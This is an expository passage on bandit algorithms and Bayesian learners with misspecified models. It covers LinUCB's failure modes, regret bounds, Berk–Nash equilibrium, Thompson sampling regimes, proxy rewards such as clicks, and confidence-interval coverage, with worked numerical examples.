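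LinUCB will then show the digest, and few people will click on it. The estimate will fall only slowly, because LinUCB fits the new data together with its 250,000 earlier observations.

| | True click rate | Estimate before showing the digest | Estimate after 90,000 displays of the digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-topic article | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.016 |
| Digest | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The learner overestimated the digest before ever showing it, and after 90,000 displays its interval for the digest, 0.08 ± 0.0075, still excludes the true value of 0.05. The fitted model always gives the digest five times the click rate of a one-topic article, so as the digest's estimate approaches 0.05, the estimates for the one-topic articles fall to about 0.01. These are now too low, so the learner keeps showing the digest instead of the one-topic articles and loses 0.02 clicks per visit.

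### Where √d comes from

In the digest example, the 25 deviations grew by a factor of 5, which is √25. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) proves that a learner can always keep this factor to about √d by choosing its measurements carefully. The proof uses Kiefer and Wolfowitz's 1960 theorem on which measurements to take.

A least-squares prediction for any arm is a weighted sum of the rewards of the arms the learner has measured. If each measured reward deviates by up to ε, the prediction can be off by up to ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The theorem guarantees that the learner can divide its measurements among the arms so that this sum is at most √d for every arm. In the example, measuring the 25 one-topic articles equally often achieves this, and the weights for the digest sum to exactly the limit (25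 × 0.2 = 5).

The best division may require measuring many arms. A nearly optimal division needs only about 4d log log d + 16 arms, but it raises the factor to √(2d). With 25 features, that is about 133 arms, even if the site has millions.

An algorithm that avoided this factor would sometimes have to try an enormous number of arms, as Lattimore and colleagues show by adapting a 2019 argument by Du and colleagues. In a space with many dimensions, a huge number of arms can have feature lists that are almost at right angles to one another. If one arm has a reward of 1 and all the others 0, a linear model can fit the rewards to within ε, because setting its weights equal to the rewarding arm's features makes it predict 1 for that arm and nearly 0 for the rest. Since any arm could be the rewarding one, a learner has to try about half of them on average before finding it.

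If the learner wants an arm within δ of the best, the number of arms it may have to try is at least

½ exp((d − 1)/8 × (ε/δ)²).

For δ = 2ε and 401 features, this is about 134,000 arms. With 25 features it is about one, so the argument matters mainly for models with hundreds of features. *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023) studies whether the √d factor can be reduced when only a few features matter. Lattimore and colleagues were only "modestly optimistic" about such a reduction.

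The factor arises because the learner is looking for the best arm. In ordinary prediction, where new cases resemble the old ones, the average squared error from misspecification is about ε², with no factor of d. A bandit learner searches for the highest prediction, and an arm can have a high prediction because the model is badly wrong about it. A site's model could therefore predict clicks well on average while the learner chooses an arm whose clicks the model badly overestimates.

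### The regret bound and wider intervals

When there are very many arms, the bound that Lattimore and colleagues prove is of order

d√T + ε√d·T,

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of learning the weights, and its average per visit shrinks towards zero. The second is the cost of the model being wrong, which stays at about ε√d per visit forever.

With ε = 0.05 and d = 25, the second term allows a loss of about 0.25 per visit. Both terms equal 2,500 after 10,000 visits. After a million visits, the first is 25,000 and the second is 250,000. The algorithm that achieves the bound works in phases. In each phase, it measures a well-chosen set of arms, fits the model, and eliminates the arms that look clearly worse, then doubles the number of measurements for the next phase. For problems with about as many arms as visits, Lattimore and colleagues show that the bound can't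 be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

A guarantee of this size is often too weak to be useful. In the digest example, the bound allows a loss of 0.25 per visit, even though no article has a click rate above 0.07. In the Yahoo ratings data, the fitted errors suggest that ε is between about 0.15 and 0.67. With 50 features, ε√d is between 1.1 and 4.7, on a scale from 0 to 4.

The same calculation shows how to repair the intervals. Lattimore and colleagues modify LinUCB by adding a second bonus,

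ε × Σ |xᵀA⁻¹xₛ|,

where the sum runs over all past displays and xₛ is the list of features of the arm shown at display s. Each term is the weight of one past reward in the current prediction, so the total is the most by which the deviations in those rewards can have shifted it. For the digest, the sum is 5 and the extra bonus is 0.25. Adding 0.05 for the digest's own deviation gives an interval of 0.35 ± 0.32, which contains the true rate of 0.05. The last 0.05 can be left out of the index, since it is the same for every arm and does not affect the choice.

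Wider intervals also change which articles the learner shows. After about 140,000 displays of the digest, the one-topic articles would have the higher index, because the extra bonus reflects how unsure the learner should be about them. In the long run, the modified rule would show the digest on about 55% of visits and lose 0.011 clicks per visit instead of 0.02. Its regret is still linear because the intervals, though now valid, never become narrow enough to identify the better articles.

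The modification needs a value for ε, which a site seldom knows. It is also slow because it has to recalculate the sum over the whole history. In *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) report that 10,000 rounds took more than seven hours, compared with 15 seconds for OFUL. Its regret was also slightly higher (433 against 405), because ε was small in their test and the extra caution did not help. They cite later work by Takemura and colleagues, who proved a similar regret bound for an algorithm that does not require a value for ε.

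### Errors smaller than the gap between arms

A prediction error is harmless if it is too small to change which arm looks best. Let Δ be the gap between the best arm and the next best. Predictions can be wrong by about ε√d, so one would expect the errors to become harmful when ε reaches Δ/√d. With a gap of 0.05 and 25 features, that threshold is 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the threshold is of this order, up to logarithmic factors. When ε is below it, their algorithm has constant regret with high probability, meaning that the total loss stops growing. When ε is above it, on some problems any algorithm with sublinear regret in the long run has linear regret at first, for a number of rounds up to the order of the number of arms. After that, a learner can avoid linear regret by ignoring the features and treating each arm separately, but this is of little use to a site whose articles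 expire before it can try them all.

In OFUL, the possible effect of the deviations on a prediction grows with the number of observations in the fit. Their algorithm limits that number, and therefore the effect, by discarding some observations. It keeps an observation only if the bonus for the chosen arm was still above a cut-off.

The constants in the theorems leave a wide range of ε that neither theorem covers. For click rewards, 25 features and Δ = 0.05, the guarantee of constant regret holds only when ε is below about 0.00002. With 1,000 arms, the lower bound applies only when ε is above about 0.23. Nearly every realistic value of ε lies between these two thresholds.

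Experiments suggest that the threshold is a better guide than these constants. In a simulation with 16 features, a gap of 0.18 and ε = 0.02, the threshold Δ/√d was 0.045. Over the last 1,000 of 10,000 rounds, OFUL added about 5 to its regret, and the new algorithm added nothing with a suitable cut-off. A cut-off that was too high discarded useful data and made the regret several times larger. Zhang and colleagues also used photographs of cats and dogs, and controlled ε by removing the pictures that a linear model fitted badly. With ε = 0.01, the new algorithm eventually did better than OFUL. With ε = 0.5, far above the threshold of about 0.04, no cut-off gave comparable performance.

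### Errors that shrink near the best arm

The misspecification level bounds the error on every arm by the same amount, but a learner can tolerate a larger error on a bad arm than on a good one. Liu, Yin and Wang (2023), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability*, therefore use a condition called gap-adjusted misspecification. Under this condition, the model's error on each arm is at most a fraction ρ < 1 of the gap between that arm's expected reward and the best arm's.

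For example, suppose the best article has a click rate of 0.30 and ρ is 0.5. The model may be wrong by at most 0.01 about an article with a rate of 0.28, but by up to 0.14 about one with a rate of 0.02. Its prediction for the second article is then at most 0.16, still well below 0.30. The model has to be exactly right about the best article, although a weaker version of the condition also allows a constant error across all articles.

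The condition makes the regret limit itself. Let r be the loss from choosing some arm. This loss is at most the loss that the best linear model predicts, plus the model's error on that arm, which is at most ρr. Rearranging gives

r ≤ (loss predicted by the linear model) / (1 − ρ).

The deviations therefore multiply the regret by a constant instead of adding a fixed loss to every round. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this condition, LinUCB has regret of order √T with changes only to its settings.

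However, their proof requires ρ to be very small, below about 1/(8d√log T). Liu and colleagues point out that 1/√log T is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds, and conclude that LinUCB can tolerate a constant level of misspecification in most practical cases, but this leaves out the factor of 8d. With only six features and a trillion rounds, the limit is about 0.004, so the model could be wrong by no more than 0.0004 about an article that is 0.10 worse than the best. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the requirement by using an elimination algorithm instead of LinUCB. It needs ρ to be of order 1/√d, which does not get stricter as T grows. The 2023 paper conjectures that some algorithm could handle any ρ below 1, but nobody in this group has found one.

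### Large errors that leave the best arm on top

Banerjee and Gopalan's condition is that the best arm has the highest estimate whatever mix of arms the learner has tried. It does not limit the size of the errors. There are infinitely many mixes, but they reduce the condition to a finite test, which fits the model exactly to the true rewards of each set of d arms with linearly independent features. If each of these fits ranks the best arm first, so does every least-squares fit, because it is a weighted average of the exact ones.

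Suppose a site has a short, a medium and a long article, and models the click rate as a straight line in length. A line has two weights, so d is 2, and the three articles give three pairs to check. If the true rates are 0.10, 0.29 and 0.30, the lines through all three pairs slope upwards and rank the long article first. The learner will therefore still find the best article, even though the misspecification level is 0.045, more than four times the gap of 0.01 and about six times the threshold Δ/√d.

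If the medium article's click rate is 0.31 instead, it is the best of the three, but a straight line cannot be highest in the middle. The learner will never settle on that article and will lose at least 0.01 expected clicks on almost every visit. The click rate changed by only 0.02, so the size of the misspecification is a poor predictor of whether it does harm.

The guarantee for LinUCB requires the condition to hold with some margin. Banerjee and Gopalan prove a bound of the same order, √T, for ε-greedy, which usually picks the arm with the highest estimate but picks one at random with probability ε, set to 1/√t in round t. The regret of ε-greedy depends on the gaps between arms and not on the misspecification level. If the best arm varies by visitor, the condition must hold for every type of visitor.

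These results are compatible with the worst-case theorems, although Banerjee and Gopalan write in the abstract of the version published in 2026 that the results "contrast sharply with worst-case analyses". A worst-case theorem shows that at least one problem with a given ε is bad, and Banerjee and Gopalan describe a set of problems that are not. The problem that Ghosh and colleagues construct is outside this set because a model fitted only to the other arms ranks the old favourite above the neglected one. The digest example is also outside it, because a model fitted to the one-topic articles ranks the digest first.

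The condition explains how a learner can succeed with a bad model, but it is less useful for deciding whether to trust one. Checking it requires the true rewards of all the arms, which are what the model is meant to estimate. Banerjee and Gopalan tested their theory on problems drawn from the favourable set, so their results do not show how many real problems belong to that set.

### Shortlists and groups of users

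A site may need to find all the good options, not just the best one, for example to give an editor a shortlist. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits*, with drug discovery as their main application. They count an arm as good if its reward is within ε of the best. For misspecified models, they prove upper bounds on the expected number of trials that their algorithm, LinFACT, needs. They also analyse how much knowing the misspecification level in advance helps.

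Model errors that are harmless when a learner only has to find the best arm can matter when it has to report every good arm. Suppose a site wants to list every article whose click rate is within 0.05 of the best, and the best rate is 0.30. An article with a rate of 0.24 should be left off. Gap-adjusted misspecification with ρ = 0.5 allows an error of 0.03 for this article, so the model could estimate its rate as 0.27 and the site would wrongly include it. The best article would still be ranked first.

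Many recommender systems group similar users and pool their data to learn faster about each person, but this can also spread the effects of misspecification from one user to another. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Clustering of Bandits with Misspecified User Models*, consider users who fall into m groups. Each group shares a linear preference model, and each user can deviate from it by up to ε in their own way.

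Their algorithm starts by linking every user to every other. It removes a link when the two users' estimated preferences differ by more than a threshold, which includes an allowance for ε so that deviations do not separate users who belong together. With this allowance, users with slightly different preferences can stay linked. Older methods pool everyone connected through any chain of links, but small differences can add up along a long chain, so the users at its ends may have little in common. Wang and colleagues therefore pool only the users directly linked to the current user, and they widen the intervals with the same extra bonus as in the modified LinUCB.

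The main term of Wang and colleagues' regret bound is ε√(md)·T, up to a logarithmic factor, where m is the number of groups. They also prove that regret of order ε√d·T is unavoidable. Together, these bounds leave open whether the regret caused by misspecification must grow with m. The algorithm needs an upper bound on ε. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is easy to supply because deviations are usually small in practice, and they cite Ghosh and colleagues in support. But Ghosh and colleagues wrote that real deviations are large in most cases, and their Yahoo data support this.

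### Applying the theorems to clicks

All these theorems assume that the observed reward is the quantity we want to maximize. If the reward is a click, they bound regret in clicks but not in user satisfaction, even when the model of clicks is perfect.

The earlier tabloid example shows this. Click rates were exactly linear in depth and sensationalism, so ε was zero. The linearity test would pass, the widened intervals would be no wider than the ordinary ones, and the gap-adjusted condition would hold with ρ = 0. LinUCB would have regret of order √T in clicks, because it would soon find the tabloid story, which has the highest click rate. But each time it showed that story instead of the investigation, it would lose 0.18 in satisfaction.

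Counting the difference between clicks and satisfaction as part of ε does not help. In the theorems, the deviation is part of the reward that the learner observes, so showing an arm more often reveals it. The learner's estimate for the digest, for example, fell from 0.35 towards the true value of 0.05 as the data came in. When clicks overstate satisfaction, showing an arm more often only adds data with the same error, so the estimate stays too high.

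The idea behind gap-adjusted misspecification does carry over, though, if one knows something about how clicks relate to satisfaction. Let B be the article with the highest satisfaction. Suppose that for every other article,

(click rate of B − its click rate) ≥ κ × (satisfaction of B − its satisfaction)

for some positive number κ. The regret in satisfaction is then at most the regret in clicks divided by κ, so a learner that does well on clicks also does well on satisfaction. If readers are glad of 80% of their clicks on every article, the condition holds with κ = 1.25. In the two-article example with the teasing headline, B has the higher satisfaction but gets fewer clicks, so no positive κ satisfies it. Because two sites with identical clicks can differ in which article satisfies readers more, a site needs some measurements of satisfaction, or an assumption in their place, to know whether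 the condition holds.

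## Long-run beliefs of Bayesian learners whose models are all wrong

Statisticians and economists have studied what Bayesian learners end up believing when every model they consider is wrong. Worst-case theorems do not cover this, since they bound only the reward that a learner with a wrong model can lose. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each model it considers and updates these probabilities as data come in. The probabilities always add up to 1, even if every model is wrong, so the learner can become certain of a false model because the alternatives fit worse.

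### The closest wrong model

Suppose an article has a click rate of 2/3, and a learner considers only two possibilities, 0.8 and 0.5, which it thinks equally likely at first. Each click multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each display without a click multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes on average by

(2/3) ln 1.6 + (1/3) ln 0.4 ≈ 0.008

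per display. These small changes add up, so the learner eventually becomes certain that the click rate is 0.8.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly a model f predicts data from a true distribution g. It is the average of ln(g(r)/f(r)) over outcomes r drawn from g. It is zero if f and g are the same and positive otherwise. In the example, the divergence is 0.049 for the model with a click rate of 0.8 and 0.057 for the other, and their difference is the 0.008 above.

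Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, in general, the learner's beliefs concentrate on the closest model. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022), the source of the numbers in this example, gives a version for a finite set of models. If the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the probability the learner assigns to the model with the smallest divergence goes to 1. If several models tie, their combined probability goes to 1.

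The theorem describes the limit, but a learner can become confident long before then. After 1,000 displays, it is at least 95% sure of one of the two click rates in about 90% of runs. It is this sure of 0.8 in about 60% of runs, and of 0.5, which is further from the truth, in about 30%.

A learner that is sure the click rate is 0.8 expects 800 clicks from the next 1,000 displays and gets about 667. This shortfall does not lower its confidence in both models, because Bayes' rule only compares the models with each other.

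### How the choice of arms changes which model is closest

Berk's theorem assumes that the data come from a fixed source, but a bandit learner's own choices determine which data it sees. Suppose there are two arms, each with normally distributed rewards of variance 1, and the learner considers two models.

| | Average reward of arm 1 | Average reward of arm 2 | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.3 | 0.5 | Arm 2 |
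| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | Arm 1 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0.5 | Arm 2 |

For rewards like these, a model's divergence on an arm is half the square of its error in predicting that arm's average reward. On arm 1, the divergence is 0.005 for model 1 and 0.045 for model 2. On arm 2, it is 0.08 for model 1 and zero for model 2. Data from arm 1 therefore favour model 1, and data from arm 2 favour model 2.

If the learner spends a fraction p of its rounds on arm 1, its data favour model 1 overall when 0.04p > 0.08(1 − p), or p > 2/3. A learner that always picks arm 1 will become certain of model 1, although model 2 is exactly right about the better arm.

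*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) points out that the learner's choices affect its data, it interprets those data through a wrong model, and the resulting beliefs change its choices again. The effect of a wrong model can therefore be hard to foresee.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the situations in which beliefs and choices can support each other indefinitely. For a single learner, an equilibrium consists of a belief and a mix of arms, meaning the fraction of rounds that the learner spends on each. It has to meet two conditions:

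1. Every arm in the mix has the highest expected reward under the belief.
2. The belief gives positive probability only to models with the smallest average divergence, weighting each arm by its fraction in the mix.

The second condition requires only that the learner's beliefs fit as well as the learner's models allow, whereas a Nash equilibrium would require them to be correct. The condition does not restrict beliefs about arms outside the mix, because those arms have zero weight.

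The two-arm example has an equilibrium in which the learner always picks arm 1 and is certain of model 1. The learner expects 0.1 from arm 2, which would actually give 0.5, but it never collects the data that would show this. Always picking arm 2 and being certain of model 2 is also an equilibrium.

In another example, from Esponda and Pouzo, a seller can charge 2 or 10, and the only equilibrium is a mix of the two prices. She sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high price, so her average revenue is 68 or 20. She assumes that average sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true averages require a = 42 and b = 4, which she has ruled out.

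If she always charged 2, her best fit would be a = 40 and b = 3, which matches her sales exactly. But this fit predicts sales of 10 units at the high price, for revenue of 100, so she would raise the price. If she always charged 10, every line that fitted her data would predict revenue of more than 50 at the low price, compared with the 20 she was getting, so she would lower it.

In the equilibrium, she charges 2 in 35 of every 36 periods and believes that a = 40 and b = 10/3. She therefore expects either price to bring in about 66.7. She expects to sell 6.7 units at the high price, more than three times the true average. She never stops charging that price entirely, because she charges it too rarely for the poor sales to affect her estimates much.

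Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium always exists in their framework and that, if a learner's behaviour settles down, it settles on an equilibrium. They do not prove that behaviour always settles down.

### Three regimes for Thompson sampling

*Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes Thompson sampling with two arms and two models. In each round, the learner draws a model from its current beliefs and picks that model's best arm. If both models have the same best arm, the learner always picks it. Its regret is then zero if that arm is actually better, and otherwise is the full gap between the arms in every round.

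If the models disagree, the outcome depends on the drift of each arm. This is the average change in the log-odds of model 1 against model 2 when the learner tries that arm once. For normal rewards with variance 1, it is

drift = (m₁ − m₂)(2g − m₁ − m₂) / 2,

where g is the arm's true average and m₁ and m₂ are the averages under the two models. The drift is positive if model 1 is closer to the truth about that arm and negative if model 2 is. Suppose arm 1 is best under model 1 and arm 2 is best under model 2. There are then three regimes, apart from borderline cases where a drift is exactly zero.

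| Regime | Data from arm 1 favour | Data from arm 2 favour | Long-run belief | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | Model 1 | Model 2 | Certainty about one model, depending on chance | Zero or the full gap between the arms |
| Uniform dominance | The same model as arm 2 | The same model as arm 1 | Certainty about that model | Zero if that model has the right best arm, otherwise the full gap |
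| Self-defeating | Model 2 | Model 1 | Permanent fluctuation | The gap times the share of rounds spent on the worse arm |

Dai and colleagues list the regret under uniform dominance as zero in their two-arm results, but their more general formula shows that this holds only if the winning model identifies the best arm correctly. For example, suppose the true averages are 0.30 and 0.35. Model 1 puts them at 0.4 and 0.3, and model 2 at 0.9 and 1.0. Model 1 is much closer on both arms, so the learner becomes certain of it. The learner then picks arm 1 and loses 0.05 in every round.

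### Locking onto the worse arm

The earlier example, with true averages of 0.3 and 0.5, is self-confirming:

- Arm 1: drift = (0.4 − 0)(0.6 − 0.4)/2 = +0.04
- Arm 2: drift = (0.1 − 0.5)(1.0 − 0.6)/2 = −0.08

A few lucky rewards from arm 1 raise the learner's belief in model 1. It then picks arm 1 more often, and the data from that arm raise the belief further. If this continues, the learner practically stops trying arm 2 and loses 0.2 per round from then on.

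If the learner starts with probability π on model 1, a continuous-time approximation based on the drifts gives its chance of locking onto arm 1 as roughly 1 − √(1 − π). This is about 29% if the learner starts with equal belief in both models, and 68% if it starts 90% sure of model 1. An appendix by Dai and colleagues gives a formula for this chance that equals 2/3 here, but 2/3 is the belief at which the drifts from the two arms cancel out. The chance should depend on the starting belief, as it does in their theorem.

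The locked-in learner overestimates the arm it picks, since it expects 0.4 and gets 0.3. It doesn't correct this error because its only alternative, model 2, predicts 0 for that arm and fits worse. It loses reward because it also underestimates arm 2, and it has too little data on arm 2 to correct that estimate. An ordinary Thompson sampler with a separate estimate for each arm would have found the better arm.

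### Alternating for ever

Now suppose the true averages are 0.2 and 0.1, and both models are too optimistic about both arms. Model 1 puts the averages at 0.6 and 0.3, and model 2 puts them at 0.3 and 0.7. The drifts are

- Arm 1: (0.6 − 0.3)(0.4 − 0.9)/2 = −0.075
- Arm 2: (0.3 − 0.7)(0.2 − 1.0)/2 = +0.16

In the self-defeating regime, a learner that believes in model 1 mostly picks arm 1, and the disappointing rewards shift its belief towards model 2. It then mostly picks arm 2, whose rewards are even more disappointing, and the belief shifts back. Dai and colleagues prove that the belief never settles, although the fraction of time it spends in any given range does settle.

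The log-odds neither rise nor fall in the long run, so the drifts from the two arms must cancel out. If the learner picks arm 1 in a fraction s of rounds, then 0.075s = 0.16(1 − s), so s is about 0.68. It picks the worse arm in the other 32% of rounds, which gives an average regret of about 0.032 per round.

Dai and colleagues note that a firm in this position would keep changing its prices even though the market stayed the same, and more data would not stop it. In their analysis, a seller who chooses between two demand models may alternate between prices forever if both models underestimate how strongly customers respond to price. She always settles on one price if both models overestimate that response, though possibly the wrong one.

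This behaviour does not require random draws. The regime depends on the truth and the models, and Dai and colleagues argue that the learner's beliefs are pushed in the same way under other belief-based rules that keep trying both arms. *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs* (2024) constructs a case with three actions and three possible beliefs in which the agent always takes the action that looks best. In that case, even the long-run shares of the actions do not settle, whereas in the two-arm example they settle at 68% and 32%.

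The more models a learner has, the less likely it is to fluctuate among all of them forever. Such fluctuation requires a mix of beliefs at which all the drifts cancel out. If the drifts are random and equally likely to have either sign, Dai and colleagues show that such a mix exists with probability 2^(1 − m) for m models, which is 1/2 for two models and 1/512 for ten. A learner with many models will usually rule out most of them, though it may keep moving between the few that remain. Real models are seldom random in this way, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

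### When clicks replace the reward

The two worked cases differ in how far the models overestimate their own best arms. Data from an arm favour the model whose prediction is closer to the arm's true average. In the self-confirming case, the models predicted 0.4 and 0 for arm 1, and the true average was 0.3, so the data favoured the more optimistic model. In the self-defeating case, they predicted 0.6 and 0.3, and the true average was 0.2, so the data favoured the less optimistic one.

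A learner that observes true rewards therefore cannot stay certain of a model that greatly overestimates its chosen arm if another model is closer to the truth about that arm. However, how much this corrects the learner's estimates depends on how accurate the other models are. In the self-defeating case, the learner drops one overoptimistic model for another. Whichever model it draws, it expects at least 0.6 from the arm it picks and gets 0.2 or less on average.

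This correction can disappear if the learner observes a proxy reward. Suppose the averages of 0.2 and 0.1 measure satisfaction, but the learner sees an engagement score instead. The score matches satisfaction for arm 1, but arm 2 has a teasing headline that adds 0.6 to its score, raising its average to 0.7.

| | Drift of arm 1 | Drift of arm 2 | Long-run behaviour | Average loss of satisfaction per round |
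|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner sees satisfaction | −0.075 | +0.16 | Alternates between the arms | 0.032 |
| Learner sees the score | −0.075 | −0.08 | Settles on arm 2 | 0.1 |

Data from both arms now favour model 2, so the learner becomes certain that arm 2 gives 0.7 in satisfaction, seven times the true figure. It predicts the score for that arm exactly, so further data only confirm the belief. Any addition above 0.4 would have led to the same belief, because it takes the score for arm 2 past 0.5, the midpoint of the two models' predictions for that arm.

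### Overconfidence that feeds on itself

A learner can also go wrong by being certain of one quantity and attributing every surprise to another. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018) study a person who overestimates their ability and is trying to learn about another factor that affects their results. The person is myopic, meaning they always choose the action they believe is best for the current period. As *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) summarises the result, learning leads this person away from the best action.

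A simple example shows how. Suppose a manager's output is

ability + effort × team quality − effort²/2,

plus some noise. The best effort level is equal to the team's quality, which is 1. The manager does not know the quality but starts with the right estimate. However, she overestimates her own ability by 0.24 and never questions it.

At an effort of 1, her output is 0.24 lower than she expects. She concludes that the team's quality is 0.76 and lowers her effort to match. Output is again 0.24 lower than it would be if she were right about her ability, but quality is now multiplied by an effort of only 0.76. To explain the gap, she has to set her estimate of quality 0.24/0.76, or about 0.32, below its true value. Her new estimate is 0.68, so she reduces her effort again.

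The table shows her effort and that of a manager who underestimates her own ability by 0.24, assuming that each manager keeps to one effort level long enough to average out the noise, then re-estimates quality from the new data.

| | Overconfident manager | Underconfident manager |
|---|---|---|
| Initial effort | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| After one revision | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| After two revisions | 0.68 | 1.19 |
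| After three revisions | 0.65 | 1.20 |
| In the long run | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| Long-run loss of output | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The overconfident manager's first revision lowers output by 0.029, and learning from further data almost triples that loss. For the underconfident manager, higher effort makes quality matter more, so her later revisions partly undo the first. Her long-run loss is a quarter of the overconfident manager's, although she is wrong about her ability by the same amount.

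If the first manager's overestimate of her ability were slightly larger, above 0.25, her effort would keep falling to the lowest possible level instead of settling.

*Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts* (2021) finds the same difference between overconfident and underconfident workers who are learning about a teammate. It also lets the worker switch to a competing model, and finds that overconfidence is then more stable than underconfidence. This could explain why overconfidence is so common without assuming that people enjoy thinking highly of themselves. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* extends the original result to people who plan ahead, and proves that greater overconfidence leads to lower effort in the long run.

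In the long run, the overconfident manager predicts her output perfectly. She underestimates quality by just enough to offset her overestimate of her ability, so comparing predicted with actual output would not reveal either mistake. A click-based learner with a fixed feedback model is in a similar position, because it attributes anything unusual about an article's clicks to the article's value.

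### Priors that leave good arms untried

More data can correct many poor priors, but in a bandit problem the prior also affects which data the learner collects.

Suppose a site has safe articles with a known click rate of 1/2 and one risky article with a true click rate of 3/4. The learner's prior puts probability p on the risky article's rate being 3/4 and probability 1 − p on it being 1/4. If p is zero, Thompson sampling always draws 1/4 for the risky article and never shows it. The site then loses an average of a quarter of a click per visit, or 250,000 clicks in a million visits, and its data never contradict the prior.

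If p is positive but tiny, the learner will eventually show the article, but the first display takes 1/p visits on average, which is 100 visits if p is 1% and a million if p is one in a million. A learner that only exploits never shows the article unless p is above 1/2. The UCB rule avoids this problem because it tries every arm at the start.

One remedy is to learn the prior from past data. In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict the next response to an article from its text and the responses so far. The learner uses this model to generate the unseen responses one after another, averages the responses for each article, and shows the article with the highest average. This is a form of Thompson sampling in which the generated responses replace a draw from the learner's beliefs.

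The learner has to generate a whole sequence of responses, because predicting only the next one does not show how much there is to learn. Cai and colleagues compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands on the same side, when nobody knows which side. The first toss has a 50% chance of heads for either coin, but only for the second coin does it reveal how every later toss will land. Methods that look only one response ahead cannot distinguish the two coins, and their regret can grow linearly.

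The main theorem of Cai and colleagues bounds the learner's average regret in terms of how well the model predicts past data, so a site could discover a bad prior before using it. In the example with p = 0, the learner predicts a click rate of 1/4 for an article whose true rate is 3/4. The divergence is 0.55 per display, about ten times that of either model in the example with a click rate of 2/3. But the site can measure this only if its records include risky articles. If its editors have always avoided them, a prior that is wrong about risky articles can still predict the past data well.

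More exploration does not always help when the prior rules out the truth. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) study a Bayesian learner with such a prior in continuous time. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) describes the learner's action in this model as controlling the drift of a Brownian motion, a quantity that fluctuates randomly around a trend. According to Dai and colleagues, the study shows that a myopic learner's beliefs converge, while those of a patient learner, which values future rewards highly, may not.

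An example with three arms shows how patience can have this effect.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

A myopic learner that gives each model a probability of one half expects 0.3 from arm 1, 0.3 from arm 2 and 0.4 from arm 3. It picks arm 3, which is the best arm. Both models make the same prediction for this arm, so the learner's beliefs do not change and it picks arm 3 forever.

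A sufficiently patient learner is willing to give up 0.1 per round for a while to find out whether arm 1 or arm 2 gives 0.6. This is reasonable given its beliefs, since a Bayesian learner in this kind of problem never expects more information to make it worse off. But neither arm gives 0.6. Arm 1 has a drift of −0.06 and arm 2 a drift of +0.06, so the data from each arm count against the model that favours it. The learner never gets an answer, and it earns 0.2 per round while the myopic learner earns 0.4. Thompson sampling fails in the same way. Arm 3 is not the best arm under either model, so the learner never picks it.

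## Statistical evidence on confidence intervals that miss the truth

In the teasing headline example, the learner's intervals were right about click rates and wrong only about satisfaction. Intervals can also miss the click rate itself if clicks vary more than the model allows, if the learner picks the highest of many estimates, or if a learner with a wrong model also chooses which data to collect.

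### Variation between days

Suppose an article's click rate averages 0.10 but varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 0.03. A site shows the article 10,000 times a day for ten days. The binomial model treats all 100,000 displays as independent, which gives a standard error of √(0.10 × 0.90 / 100,000), or about 0.00095. The variation between days adds 0.03²/10 to the variance of the average, so the true standard error is about 0.0095, ten times as large. A nominal 95% interval from the binomial model contains the long-run click rate only about 15% of the time.

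More displays per day lower the coverage. With a million a day, the binomial interval becomes ten times narrower, but the true standard error stays at about 0.0095, so coverage falls below 2%. More days reduce the true standard error, but the interval narrows at the same rate, so coverage stays at 15%. The average takes about 1,000 days to reach the standard error that the binomial model gives for ten days.

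The site can detect this problem in its own data, because the ten daily click rates differ far more than the binomial model predicts. If the days are independent, the site can fix the interval by computing the standard error from the spread of the daily rates.

Sweeney and colleagues simulated how such variation affects a Thompson sampler that chooses between two page designs, with response rates of 0.20 and 0.21. Their data contain 500 visitors a day for each design. With two standard models that ignore the extra variation, the sampler sent most visitors to the worse design early on and recovered before the experiment ended in only some runs. If the site had stopped the test as soon as one design had a 95% probability of being better, it would have picked the worse one on the first day in both runs they show.

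This is more likely when days differ, as a rough calculation shows. After one day with 500 visitors per design, the worse design reaches 95% if its observed rate is about 0.042 higher than the other's. This happens about 2% of the time if responses are purely binomial, and about 15% of the time if each design's rate also varies between days with a standard deviation of 0.03.

Sweeney and colleagues tried splitting visitors equally between the two designs for the first days of the test, without letting the test stop during that period. Ten days of equal splitting always prevented the error. Seven days sometimes prevented it for the model that pulls the two designs' estimates towards each other, but never for the model that estimates each design separately. They also built a model that estimates the variation between days from the data. This model moved visitors to the better design without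 a fixed waiting period, and its intervals had good coverage.

The coverage check showed that one of the standard models was overconfident about the design it favoured. Coverage for the other design looked acceptable only because few visitors had seen that design. A learner's own data can therefore fail to reveal an error about an arm it has rarely chosen.

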